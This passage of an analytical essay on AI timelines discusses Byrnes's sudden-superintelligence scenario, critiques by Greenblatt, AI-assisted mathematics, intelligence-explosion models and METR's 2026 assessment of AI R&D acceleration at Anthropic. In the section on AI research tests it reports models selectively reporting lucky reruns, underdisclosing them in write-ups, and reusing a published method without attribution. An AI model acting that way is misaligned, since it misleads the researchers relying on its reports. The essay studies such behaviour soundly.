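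Even a method that suits the hardware might not improve at the old rate. The transformer's error fell faster with compute than the LSTM's did, and another paradigm could improve faster or slower than the transformer. The rate would stay the same only if it depended mainly on spending and chips, and spending might fall if progress stalled, because lenders are financing data centres on the expectation that AI will keep improving. When expert systems, the hand-written programs of the 1980s, disappointed their buyers, funding fell, and deep learning didn't take over for another two decades. Computers were far too slow for deep learning at the time, so a gap that long is less likely now.

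A simple example shows how much these assumptions matter. Suppose that a milestone is ten doublings of METR's time horizon away. At 3.6 months each, AI will reach it in three years. Now suppose that LLMs stall after four doublings:

| What happens after the stall | Time to the milestone |
|---|---|
| Six months of searching, then the old rate | 3.5 years |
| Two years of searching, then the old rate | 5 years |
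| Two years of searching, then half the old rate | 6.8 years |
| Nine years of searching, then the old rate | 12 years |

The first row is Alexander's scenario, where extrapolation does well. The last row uses the median wait from his own Lindy calculation, and there extrapolation is off by nine years. The first row is most believable if the successor is closely related to the LLM and some company is already testing it. It is much less believable if the successor is as different as the brain-like algorithm Byrnes expects, for which he gives a wide range of dates.

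## Could a small team turn an obscure method into superintelligence within two years?

Nobody can predict when a new paradigm will arrive, and Byrnes (2025) argues in *Foom & Doom 1* that forecasters also won't have several years to watch it improve before it matters. He expects a small group with a handful of chips to turn a method that almost nobody considers important into superintelligence within two years. Yudkowsky's version of foom relied on an AI improving itself. Byrnes thinks this could happen too, but that a good enough learning algorithm would reach superintelligence without it.

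### An algorithm known only by its results

The cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, has roughly 100 million repeating units, each with about six layers of cells. Byrnes thinks nearly all of it runs the same learning algorithm, which starts out random and learns from whatever input it receives. The instructions for building a brain have to fit in the genome, and not much evolution separates people from chimpanzees. Yet people used this one design to invent farming, science and rockets, which it didn't evolve for.

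Neuroscientists have dozens of contradictory theories about how the cortex works. Byrnes argues that none of them is both correct and complete, because if one were, someone could program it and get a system that can see, reason and found companies, and so far simulations have produced only toy systems. The cortex therefore runs a powerful learning algorithm that nobody knows how to write down.

He also believes that LLMs will never match it, however far developers scale them, but says he won't defend this in the essay. The cortex shows that another route to human abilities exists, but not how far that route is from existing methods. In the comments, one reader cited the neuroscientist Beren Millidge's opinion that machine learning has already uncovered many of the cortex's secrets. Another, who had modelled the basal ganglia, a deeper part of the brain, thought the cortex does roughly what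 a transformer does and that LLMs lack the deeper parts. If so, developers might be able to add the missing pieces to an LLM, and progress would probably continue from where LLMs are now.

A short algorithm can take a long time to find. Greenblatt, who wrote the most detailed reply, thinks a 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern LLM, though researchers needed many years to develop it.

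### Two months on ten chips

Byrnes guesses that developers could train human-level AI from scratch on about one gaming graphics card, with a thousandth of the compute that went into leading LLMs in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, so a thousandth is 2 × 10²². If an Nvidia H100 chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of its rated peak, ten of them would finish in five million seconds, or 58 days.

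This roughly fits Byrnes's other estimates in the essay. He expects researchers to use about ten H100s to train a system to adult level in a couple of weeks, which implies about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP. The gaming card fits less well, because at a quarter of an H100's speed it would need more than six years for 2 × 10²² FLOP, while Byrnes suggests many months. His figure of a thousandth is therefore best read as an upper limit.

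The figure of 2 × 10²² FLOP is low compared with most estimates for the brain. Spread over 30 years, it is about 2 × 10¹³ operations a second, a fiftieth of the common estimate of 10¹⁵. Greenblatt's rough figure for a human lifetime is 3 × 10²³ FLOP, the same as for training GPT-3. In 2025, he estimated that this much compute cost about $200,000 and expected the cost to fall to about $30,000 within five years.

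At the 2025 price, Byrnes's training run would cost about $13,000, and one 50 times larger would cost about $670,000. Even if Byrnes's estimate were 50 times too low, a small start-up could still afford the run, though a gaming card would not be enough.

Developing the algorithm would take many runs, however. Two years leave room for only 12 two-month runs in a row, so the team would need more chips or would have to learn most of what it needs from shorter tests. To learn in two weeks what a person learns in 20 years of growing up, the system would have to learn about 500 times faster. Byrnes expects a speed-up of more than a hundredfold from faster processing, from many copies learning in parallel and from avoiding human inefficiencies. The team would also have to supply experience that quickly, which is possible with text and simulations but not with chemistry experiments.

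### Why usefulness would come late

The two years start when the new method becomes clearly relevant, for example by doing intellectual work that LLMs can't. Byrnes thinks most of the difficulty comes before that point, because the method wouldn't learn by imitation. In his view, imitating human text made LLMs useful early but also limits how far beyond human knowledge they can go.

People learn from one another differently from how LLMs learn from text. If Alice doesn't understand something Bob says, she asks what he means instead of repeating it the next time the subject comes up. Deaf children in Nicaragua who had no grammatical language created one themselves, which an LLM that had never seen grammatical text would not do. A brain-like system would have to work its way up to human understanding from nothing, as AlphaZero did in chess and Go. Byrnes can't think of an obstacle that would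 stop such a system from becoming superhuman but wouldn't have stopped it earlier, before it could use language or do useful work.

Once the system reached human level, its developers could make it larger, run it faster, copy it and let the copies share what they learn. Byrnes estimates that going from a clearly relevant method to superintelligence would take 0 to 30 person-years of research. A team of 15 could do 30 person-years of work in two years. *AI 2027* assumed that the same progress would take millions of person-years. At the low end of Byrnes's range, a single training run would take the method from clear relevance to superintelligence, perhaps within a week.

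Byrnes's gap to superintelligence is short partly because he measures it from when a new method first impresses people. As LLMs improve, a new method has to do more to impress anyone, which leaves less distance to superintelligence. If LLMs could already match the best experts at everything, a new method would have to be superhuman to impress people. But LLMs would then have transformed the world before the method arrived, and Byrnes expects it to arrive in a world much like today's.

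Another commenter suggested that the brain might depend on, say, 20 separate innovations, each hard to find. Evolution works in small steps, so each innovation was probably useful before the next appeared. Suppose each takes five person-years to rediscover. If the system first does something impressive with 14 of them in place, the other six take 30 person-years, the top of Byrnes's range. If it does so with only five, the other 15 take 75 person-years.

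Someone else replied that engineers copying a steam engine part by part may have nothing that runs until they fit the last part, even though its inventors improved it gradually. Byrnes's estimate depends on AI research following the same pattern. That is possible, but neither the size of the genome nor the uniformity of the cortex shows that AI researchers would find the parts in an order that leaves nothing working until the last one.

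### Weaker versions and larger clusters

Greenblatt starts from Christiano's rule that a worse version of a technology nearly always comes first. Developers might combine a crude version of the brain's algorithm with an LLM, so that its benefits change the existing trend instead of replacing it. They could also train the crude version to imitate far more human data than any person gets, much as the original AlphaGo learned from human games before it played against itself.

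Byrnes answered that forcing Alice to repeat whatever Bob says would make it harder for her to learn. He also thinks the brain has nothing to offer LLMs that their developers don't already know about, apart from the cortex's algorithm. Greenblatt replied that what matters is whether developers can make some use of human data, even if the brain's own algorithm doesn't. Greenblatt's position seems stronger, because companies already have trillions of words of text and would gain a lot from a product that worked sooner.

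Greenblatt also expects large computer clusters to reach each level of ability before small ones. If an early version of the algorithm were a thousand times less efficient than Byrnes estimates, it would need 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the amount OpenAI used for GPT-4. A leading company could run it immediately, while a small team would have to wait until the algorithm was a thousand times better. The company would be three years ahead if efficiency improved tenfold a year, or three months ahead if it improved tenfold a month. Greenblatt expects someone with a much bigger cluster to have a system that automates large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

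A large cluster gives a company no lead if the company considers the method a dead end. The transformer had only a modest advantage over older networks at small scale, so a company could easily make this mistake with another method. Byrnes's scenario therefore depends on the large companies ignoring the method until a small team has made it efficient. That has become harder to believe now that investors are putting billions of dollars into companies pursuing alternatives to LLMs, such as Silver's.

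### From skilled to strongly superhuman

Byrnes says AlphaZero needed very little extra work to go from the level of a skilled human to far above any human. Greenblatt tried to measure this distance in standard deviations of ability among Go players. He puts a skilled player about 2 standard deviations above the median and the best human at 4.5. He counts 3 above the best human, or 7.5, as strongly superhuman, which is about 5.5 above a skilled player.

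Greenblatt's data come from AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's immediate predecessor. Between hours 15 and 40 of one training run, it went from about the level of the thousandth-best human to somewhat better than the best. It gained roughly 1.9 standard deviations with 2.7 times the compute, or more than 4 per tenfold increase. Greenblatt thinks comparisons within a single run exaggerate the rate, since the final version used a larger network and trained for much longer. He estimates 2 to 4 standard deviations per tenfold increase, and 30 to 300 times more compute for the whole distance.

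For AI in general, he expects a gain of only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase once systems match the top humans. At that rate, gaining 5.5 standard deviations takes about 4.6 tenfold increases (5.5/1.2), or roughly a 40,000-fold increase.

The table below starts from Byrnes's assumption that ten H100s running for two months are enough to produce a skilled human's ability. The last column uses Greenblatt's estimate that two years of overall AI progress, including better methods, are equivalent to a 400-fold increase in compute.

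| Standard deviations gained per tenfold increase | Compute multiple for the whole distance | H100s needed to finish in two months | Time at the industry's pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7 | 30 | 300 | 1.1 years |
| 2.2 | 300 | 3,000 | 1.9 years |
| 1.2 | 40,000 | 400,000 | 3.5 years |

At AlphaZero's rate, an obscure method could lead to superintelligence within Byrnes's two years, and a well-funded start-up could rent the chips. At Greenblatt's rate it would take 3.5 years, which is still fast, but only a very large company could supply 400,000 H100s. The calculation therefore gives more reason to doubt that a small team could do it than that it could happen quickly.

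Better algorithms could reduce the number of chips needed, and running many fast copies of a skilled system would make it more powerful without more training. Greenblatt also guesses that a human brain ten times larger, once it had adapted, might gain about 4 standard deviations of IQ. If a brain-like AI improved that quickly, 24 times the compute would cover the whole distance. But Go has simple rules and gives perfect feedback, so AlphaZero's rate of improvement may be unusually high.

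Greenblatt gives about a 3% chance that a small team with less computing power than 32 H100s will go from unimpressive AI to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any better-equipped group has built powerful AI. This is much narrower than Byrnes's claim, which allows two years. Greenblatt gives about a 10% chance of a sudden advance worth at least two years of AI progress before AI can fully automate AI research. He thinks people working on AI safety somewhat underrate this possibility.

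### Hidden ideas and the Riemann hypothesis

Byrnes says the next paradigm will probably arrive between 2030 and 2050, though he doesn't know when and "nobody else does either". He won't rule out superintelligence by 2030, because it took only five years to get from the first LLMs in 2018 to GPT-4. He doubts it will happen sooner, based on his own impression of how far the research has got. One commenter saw no compelling reason to expect a better paradigm within ten years if LLMs stall. Greenblatt gave about a 20% chance of human-level AI within a decade in that case, partly because researchers can now run many experiments that each use about as much compute as a human brain does in a lifetime.

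Byrnes argues that a simple and enormously valuable algorithm could exist even though companies spending billions on AI haven't found it. He concedes that such oversights are rare, but lists a few, including wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin. He also uses the example of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, which was still unsolved in 2025 despite a $1 million prize. He argues that even billions of dollars might not have produced a proof, and that the proof could still be simple, since many elegant proofs took a lot of work to discover.

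On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, probably more than people had ever written in the language, according to Williams's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after they had confirmed that the code proves the right statement and several independent programs had checked the proof.

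Byrnes's analogy still holds, because the problem had a solution that nobody found for 167 years. It is unclear whether that solution is simple. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions run to more than 250,000 pages. But in a letter quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alpöge credits "simple, new" ideas in a toy version of the problem and expects others to shorten the proof massively.

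The evidence fits Byrnes's prediction about LLMs less well. He expected them to help find the next paradigm only in the way that search engines and programming libraries have helped earlier research. Alpöge describes Claude doing more than a search engine does. He says he guided the work to the right setting, after which Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". He describes tens of contributions that astonished him, including the right length for a chain of transformations that the argument depends on.

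Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, objects that current AI could not have found the proof alone, because the proof took months of guidance from an exceptional mathematician. That is fair. Anthropic reported in August that an earlier attempt by Claude had failed to settle the hypothesis, although it produced a new related result. But other work has needed much less help. The same month, a team of Claude agents took 11 days to write a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. According to Anthropic, the only mathematics people wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem. That project formalised a known result, but Torres also cites 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of them from a single prompt.

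Lean can't verify that a new learning algorithm will work well at scale, so success in mathematics doesn't carry over directly. But the search would be easier to automate if Byrnes's own compute estimate is right. If a full test needs only ten chips for two months, and a preliminary test much less, a company could have thousands of LLM agents propose and test algorithms. The most likely discoverer would then be a company with the best LLMs and a lot of compute, rather than a small team.

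Byrnes partly anticipated this. He wrote that even if LLMs do find the new paradigm, he isn't sure he cares, because his subject is what happens afterwards. If LLMs speed up the search, his estimate of zero to two years can still hold, but his dates are harder to defend. A week before the Riemann proof, forecasts on the site Metaculus still put it in 2035, and in July they had put it in the 2040s. Mowshowitz cautions that many forecasters hadn't updated their numbers, but this was still a very large error about a problem that everyone in the field knew.

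The final steps also took only six weeks in Alpöge's timeline, which runs from a related announcement by OpenAI on 6 October to 16 November. Such quick progress after a wait of 167 years resembles the pattern Byrnes expects. But the first step was public and came from a rival company, which fits Greenblatt's expectation that partial results will appear first and well-equipped competitors will use them.

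### Byrnes's position in 2026

In a February 2026 interview, nine months before the proof, Byrnes still expected the next paradigm to go from almost unknown to radical superintelligence within a year or two, or even less. But he withdrew his earlier statement that LLMs would plateau. He said they may keep improving in some respects without ever matching a brain in others, just as chess programs have never stopped getting better at chess. Asked whether LLMs' progress had surprised him, he said he supposed it had, though he had never held a strong opinion about how far they would get.

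He said an LLM might invent a new mathematical concept but couldn't spend months building on it, because the concept would exist only in the model's context window, the text it can process at one time, and would not change its parameters. He thinks millions of LLMs sealed in a data centre for thousands of years would not create new sciences as people did. He expects that if they trained on their own conclusions, they would lock in their mistakes and gradually get worse.

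The Riemann proof is evidence against a broad version of this limit. Its 17 million lines are surely far more than Claude could hold in its context window. The Lean files could serve as external memory, and Lean could reject mistakes before they spread. Most fields have no such checker, and Alpöge was there to direct the work, so the limit may still hold for laboratory science or business. Byrnes also still makes the larger argument. In July 2026, he added a note to *Foom & Doom 1* saying that the long series of improvements behind LLMs happened because they use so much data and compute, which a brain-like system wouldn't.

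### A scenario with almost no warning

If Byrnes is right, people who track AI trends would have almost nothing to measure. The new systems would still be less impressive than today's LLMs two years or less before superintelligence. The team wouldn't need investors to pay for a data centre, so it would have little reason to sell an early version. Its engineers would also gain more by improving the system than by releasing it. METR would have no reason to test it. Governments could miss it even if they monitored every large data centre, and Byrnes thinks tens of thousands of groups would be able to train such a system once the method was known.

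Early signs of such a method might still be public. Byrnes thinks the next paradigm will come from researchers who experiment with toy models and publish their results, and an early version might earn money in robotics. He compares its likely status to that of probabilistic programming, a way of building statistical models. Probabilistic programming has enthusiasts and a few commercial uses, but most people in AI ignore it. Many lines of research fit that description. If a hundred of them look equally promising and one becomes the next paradigm, someone who raises the alarm about each will be wrong 99 times.

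A lack of warning signs isn't evidence for the theory, because the world would look the same if no new paradigm were coming. Byrnes also declines to describe how the missing algorithm might work, because he thinks the world isn't ready for it. This is consistent with his fears, but it keeps others from checking an important part of his case.

Other parts can be tested. Byrnes predicts that LLMs will never found a company and build it up to $1 billion in annual revenue without human help, so a single success would prove him wrong about LLMs. It would also count against him if neuroscientists worked out the cortex's algorithm and found that it needs a data centre. A brain-like AI that stayed at the level of an average office worker for five years would refute his estimate of 0 to 30 person-years, though this test can't begin until the new paradigm exists.

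The rival theory, that AI becomes useful gradually, predicted that companies would invest enormous sums in it well before superintelligence, and they have. Greenblatt thinks the sudden-jump theory predicted almost nothing about investment, so he shifts the odds by about a factor of two towards gradual progress. Someone who was initially 90% confident in a sudden jump would still be 82% confident after this shift.

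The passage of time also provides evidence, but slowly. Suppose someone gives Byrnes's scenario a one-half chance of ever happening, spread evenly over the years from 2030 to 2050. If it hasn't happened by 2040, they should lower that probability to one third.

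## What happens to the trend when AI does AI research?

Byrnes's scenario requires a new learning algorithm. Progress could also speed up with the methods companies already have, because AI now does part of the research that improves AI. Good described this loop in 1965, and whether it accelerates or fades depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

### When the loop speeds up

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, reduce the question to one number, r. Suppose AI does all of a company's research on a fixed set of chips. Then r is the number of times software efficiency (the amount of AI work the company gets from those chips) doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

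If r is exactly 1, doubling the total research effort to date doubles software efficiency, so the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Doubling the total again requires twice as much new work, but with twice as many researchers it takes the same time as before. If r is above 1, the workforce grows faster than the work required, so each doubling takes less time than the last. If r is below 1, AI keeps improving, but each doubling takes longer.

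In this simple model, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^((1 − r)/r) times as long as the one before. If the first takes six months, small differences in r soon produce very different futures:

| r | Second doubling takes | Ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) take |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 8.1 months | 27 years |
| 1 | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 5.3 months | 3.1 years |
| 1.5 | 4.8 months | 2.2 years |

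Nobody knows r well enough to choose a row. A 2025 model by Davidson and Tom Houlden used values from 0.4 to 3.6, centred on about 1.2. Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, think the data behind the whole debate are weaker than most people realise, and that experiments would do most to improve them.

In the newest estimate, from Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), AI research becomes a self-sustaining acceleration in 49% of simulations. The model separates capability, which lets AI take over a larger share of research tasks, from efficiency, which lets it do more work per chip on tasks it has already taken over. The acceleration requires both to improve fast enough, and neither can make up for the other. Tadepalli finds that capability is probably improving fast enough, while efficiency is so close to the required rate that it could fall on either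 side.

### Experiments need chips

AI researchers also need compute to test their ideas, so a shortage of chips would limit their progress. In one model, by Greenblatt, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Ten times the labour with the same compute then gives only 3.5 times the progress.

If r measures the return on labour and compute together, and compute is fixed, the loop speeds up only when 0.55 × r is above 1. This raises the threshold for r from 1 to about 1.8, higher than any value in the table. That threshold is probably too pessimistic, because more efficient software also reduces the compute that many experiments need. If the compute needed for every experiment fell in proportion to efficiency gains, the threshold would return to 1. But some ideas can be shown to work only at the largest scale, and those tests would still need a lot of compute.

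The transformer was one such idea, since its advantage over the LSTM grew with compute. If much of past progress came from such methods, estimates of r based on history will be too high for a company whose compute has stopped growing. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts the objection but thinks its effect is small if companies measure their progress every few months, as he guesses they do. Comparing this quarter's methods with last quarter's at the same scale leaves out the growing advantage of any method that both quarters' models use. He wants companies to publish the measurements that would settle this.

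### What METR found at Anthropic

The best evidence on how this loop works in practice comes from one company. For eleven weeks between August and October 2026, a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen of its employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

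The main public evidence comes from Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index of ability, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

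The case for acceleration also depends heavily on models the public has never used. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that public models alone could suggest that progress jumped once with Anthropic's Mythos and then continued at its old rate. The scores of newer internal models don't fit that explanation. Epoch AI's index covers public models, not these internal ones, which may explain why it has climbed at a steady rate since 2024.

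METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause, though it thinks factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025. Speed-ups from different causes multiply, so 80% of a doubling is a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.7, and the other causes contribute the remaining 2^0.2, or about 1.15. At the ends of METR's range, the same calculation gives AI a factor of 1.2 or 2.4.

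Outsiders can check the acceleration much better than they can check its cause. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that the material could help other developers. The redactions cover estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, says they also cover METR's reasons for crediting most of the speed-up to AI. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the full version. Outsiders therefore have to decide how far to trust the 80% figure, which is a judgement by people who saw the data.

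Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, proposes a much lower share for AI. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become faster has a strong reason to buy them more compute for experiments, which is separate from the training compute METR ruled out. Counting this compute brings AI's share below 50%, which would make its factor less than 1.4.

Anthropic might not have bought the extra chips without AI's help, so AI could still be partly responsible for the resulting gains. But the distinction between more chips and better software matters for a forecast, because a feedback loop that needs more and more chips will weaken when spending levels off, unlike one that runs on better software alone.

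### How much faster the researchers must be

A doubling of overall progress requires a much larger speed-up in the work of individual researchers. Cotra estimates it in three steps.

Progress comes partly from larger training runs, which AI has not accelerated. If better algorithms normally supply half of all progress, they have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress, or 2.5 times as fast if they normally supply two-thirds. Cotra uses a range of two to three, allowing for doubt about AI's share.

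Algorithms in turn come from labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and compute for experiments grows no faster than before, labour has to speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour. Cotra's final guess is about tenfold, as if each researcher had ten days for every calendar day. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold.

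Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2021 to 2024. In July, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal opinion, estimated from this figure, using standard economic models, that researchers' output had sped up more than twofold if the code was as good and as concise as before. That is far above what most people expected. Greenblatt, for instance, had expected AI to speed up overall progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Others at METR disagreed with Kwa's estimate.

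Cotra's tenfold figure depends heavily on the assumption about experiments. If Tadepalli is right that compute for experiments also grew faster, the same progress needs much less labour. The staff's estimate agrees with Cotra's, but people are poor judges of how much faster a tool makes them.

### How the AI Futures Project changed its dates

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, revised its forecasts three times in 2026. The first two revisions are mainly about an automated coder, an AI so good at coding that a leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The third is about a superhuman AI researcher, which a company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

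| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before April 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| 10 November | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The change in April came mostly from METR's time horizons. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) adopted METR's new set of tasks and added several recent models. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to four. He also lowered the 80% horizon he expected an automated coder to need from three working years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At four months per doubling, the lower requirement alone brings the date forward by about six months.

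It also shows the weakness of the method, since nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) therefore added two other measures, AI companies' revenue and coding uplift, which is the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no speedup, so the forecasters extrapolate the amount above 1.

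Kokotajlo estimated that current uplift is 2, that its excess over 1 doubles every five months, and that an automated coder would provide an uplift of 20. The excess would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028. If current uplift were only 1.2, it would arrive about a year later. That lower figure is the top of the range in a METR study that probably understated uplift.

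The full model uses these measures to estimate how much effective compute (training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms) an automated coder needs. It then simulates how automated coding and better research judgement speed up further progress. In August, the three measures gave similar dates, but the forecasters still disagreed widely. Lifland's 80% range for an automated coder ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

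By 10 November, all the forecasters expected a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites METR's report as the largest single reason. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had put a 50% chance on reaching that milestone by the end of 2028. In his version of the model, there was less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026.

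The new forecast combines several extrapolations:

| What the forecasters extrapolate | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| AI's skill at choosing which experiments to run, in a straight line | July to September 2027 |
| Speed-up from AI per point on the ability index | July to December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | Late 2027 |
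| Staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |

The dates agree well, but the methods share much of their evidence. Most of them rely on data from Anthropic, and an error in METR's estimate would affect several at once. The earliest date needs particular caution because it comes from the few simulated histories that matched an observation that was very unlikely under the model. The forecasters haven't worked out why the model was wrong, but the observation may be too high. Tadepalli's figure, published 18 days after the new forecast, implies that AI's factor is below 1.4, which would make the gap between the model and the observation smaller.

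The group also gives a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. This forecast goes well beyond METR's evidence, which covers benchmark scores on well-specified tasks.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers the METR report strong evidence that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than he had thought, but only moderate evidence that progress will then run away. A twofold speed-up from extra labour rules out the view that a shortage of compute blocks almost all gains, but a shortage could still start to limit progress at a fivefold or tenfold speed-up.

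### What AI researchers couldn't do

In two tests from the summer and autumn of 2026, AI models attempted whole research projects and got poor results. In the first, reported in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a new method for the later stages of training. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. Epoch compared their methods with one that human researchers had recently published, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen that paper.

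GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement. A generous assessment would give Sol 35%, but its method slowed training considerably and seemed to copy earlier work. Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs and reported the luckier results. This can look like progress even when nothing has improved, because the best of ten identical runs scores on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. Fable's reasoning described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing.

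GPT-6 Astra, whose training data probably included the paper, got the highest score by partly rebuilding the human method, without mentioning where the idea came from. Fable 5.1 tried the same method and gave up after several failed experiments. Carrying out a good idea was therefore also difficult, although Epoch says recent models do far better than those of a year ago.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested judgement more directly. They gave the central question of each of two unpublished papers to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use and chips for experiments. The researchers who wrote those papers then reviewed the agents' papers as if for a leading conference. The agents had done all the engineering without help, but the reviewers rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

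The two agents began with ideas much like those of the human authors, then abandoned them after tests on small or artificial datasets. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half their budget for model use unspent. They asked other AI systems dozens of times to review their drafts and never received an acceptance. The AI reviewers identified many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

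The study can't give a reliable failure rate because it included only two papers and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the submissions. But a repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software reproduced nearly all the same failures.

### How both findings could be true

People at Anthropic choose the projects and correct the agents, whereas the agents in the two tests worked without human involvement. According to METR, AI working alone could not yet produce major advances in the core areas of training, although researchers reported "signs of life".

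Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, use Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, to explain how speeding up only part of a project limits the gain for the whole. If AI does half the work a hundred times faster and people do the rest at their old speed, the project goes about twice as fast. If AI does 90% of the work at that speed, the project goes about nine times as fast. Even faster AI could not raise this above ten times, because people would still do the remaining 10% at their old speed.

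By this arithmetic, Cotra's tenfold estimate requires AI to do at least 90% of the work that used to fill researchers' time. The two tests are consistent with that only if the judgement AI lacks takes up less than a tenth of a researcher's day. This is conceivable, because researchers spend a lot of time writing code, running experiments and fixing failures. But further acceleration would then depend almost entirely on AI acquiring that judgement, and the current rate of progress measured by METR doesn't show when it will.

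Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to automate AI research within a couple of years. He thinks automated research will then make so much progress in one year that AI will match the best human experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in 2026 he would have said that superintelligence was most of a decade away. His confidence comes partly from AI's results in fields where a program can check the answer, but both tests suggest that judgement is the hardest part of research to check.

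### Sooner, but hardly easier to date

Automated research could bring the next architectural breakthrough forward without making its date easier to predict. Under Lindy's law, the middle half of the possible waits for another advance as important as the transformer runs from three to 27 years. If the search becomes twice as fast, that range shrinks to between 1.5 and 13.5 years. But METR's figure for the speedup could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3, which widens the range to between one and 21 years. The median wait is shorter than it was without the speedup, but the longest wait in the range is now about 21 times the shortest, up from nine times.

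Even this assumes that the search for a new paradigm speeds up as much as work on existing models. AI helps most where a program can score the result, so it may mainly speed up improvements to LLMs. Companies would then have more reason to use their computer chips for LLMs instead of for ideas that might take years to produce results.

Smaller inventions could become more predictable. If AI agents eventually match typical human inventions on tests like Epoch's, a company might learn how many useful ideas it gets on average from a given amount of compute, and plan accordingly. That average would still be little help in predicting the rare idea that changes the slope of a scaling law.

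Outsiders may not be able to see the average either. In Tadepalli's simulations, uncertainty about the rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty over whether the loop sustains itself, more than any other factor. The evidence Anthropic redacted from METR's report includes Anthropic's own estimates of algorithmic progress, which bear directly on that rate.

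## Will AI transform the world within ten years?

Faster AI research may bring powerful AI sooner, but people still have to put it to use before much changes outside the laboratory. Whether AI transforms the world by the end of 2036 therefore depends on adoption as well as invention, and on what "transform" means.

### Growth and work

Economic growth is one measure of transformation. US output grew by an average of 2.4% a year from 2021 to 2025 (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*). At that rate the economy would take 29 years to double, compared with seven years at 10% growth.

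Another measure is whether AI does more than half of the intellectual work that people did for pay in 2026, counted in hours. Those people might keep their jobs and spend the time on something else.

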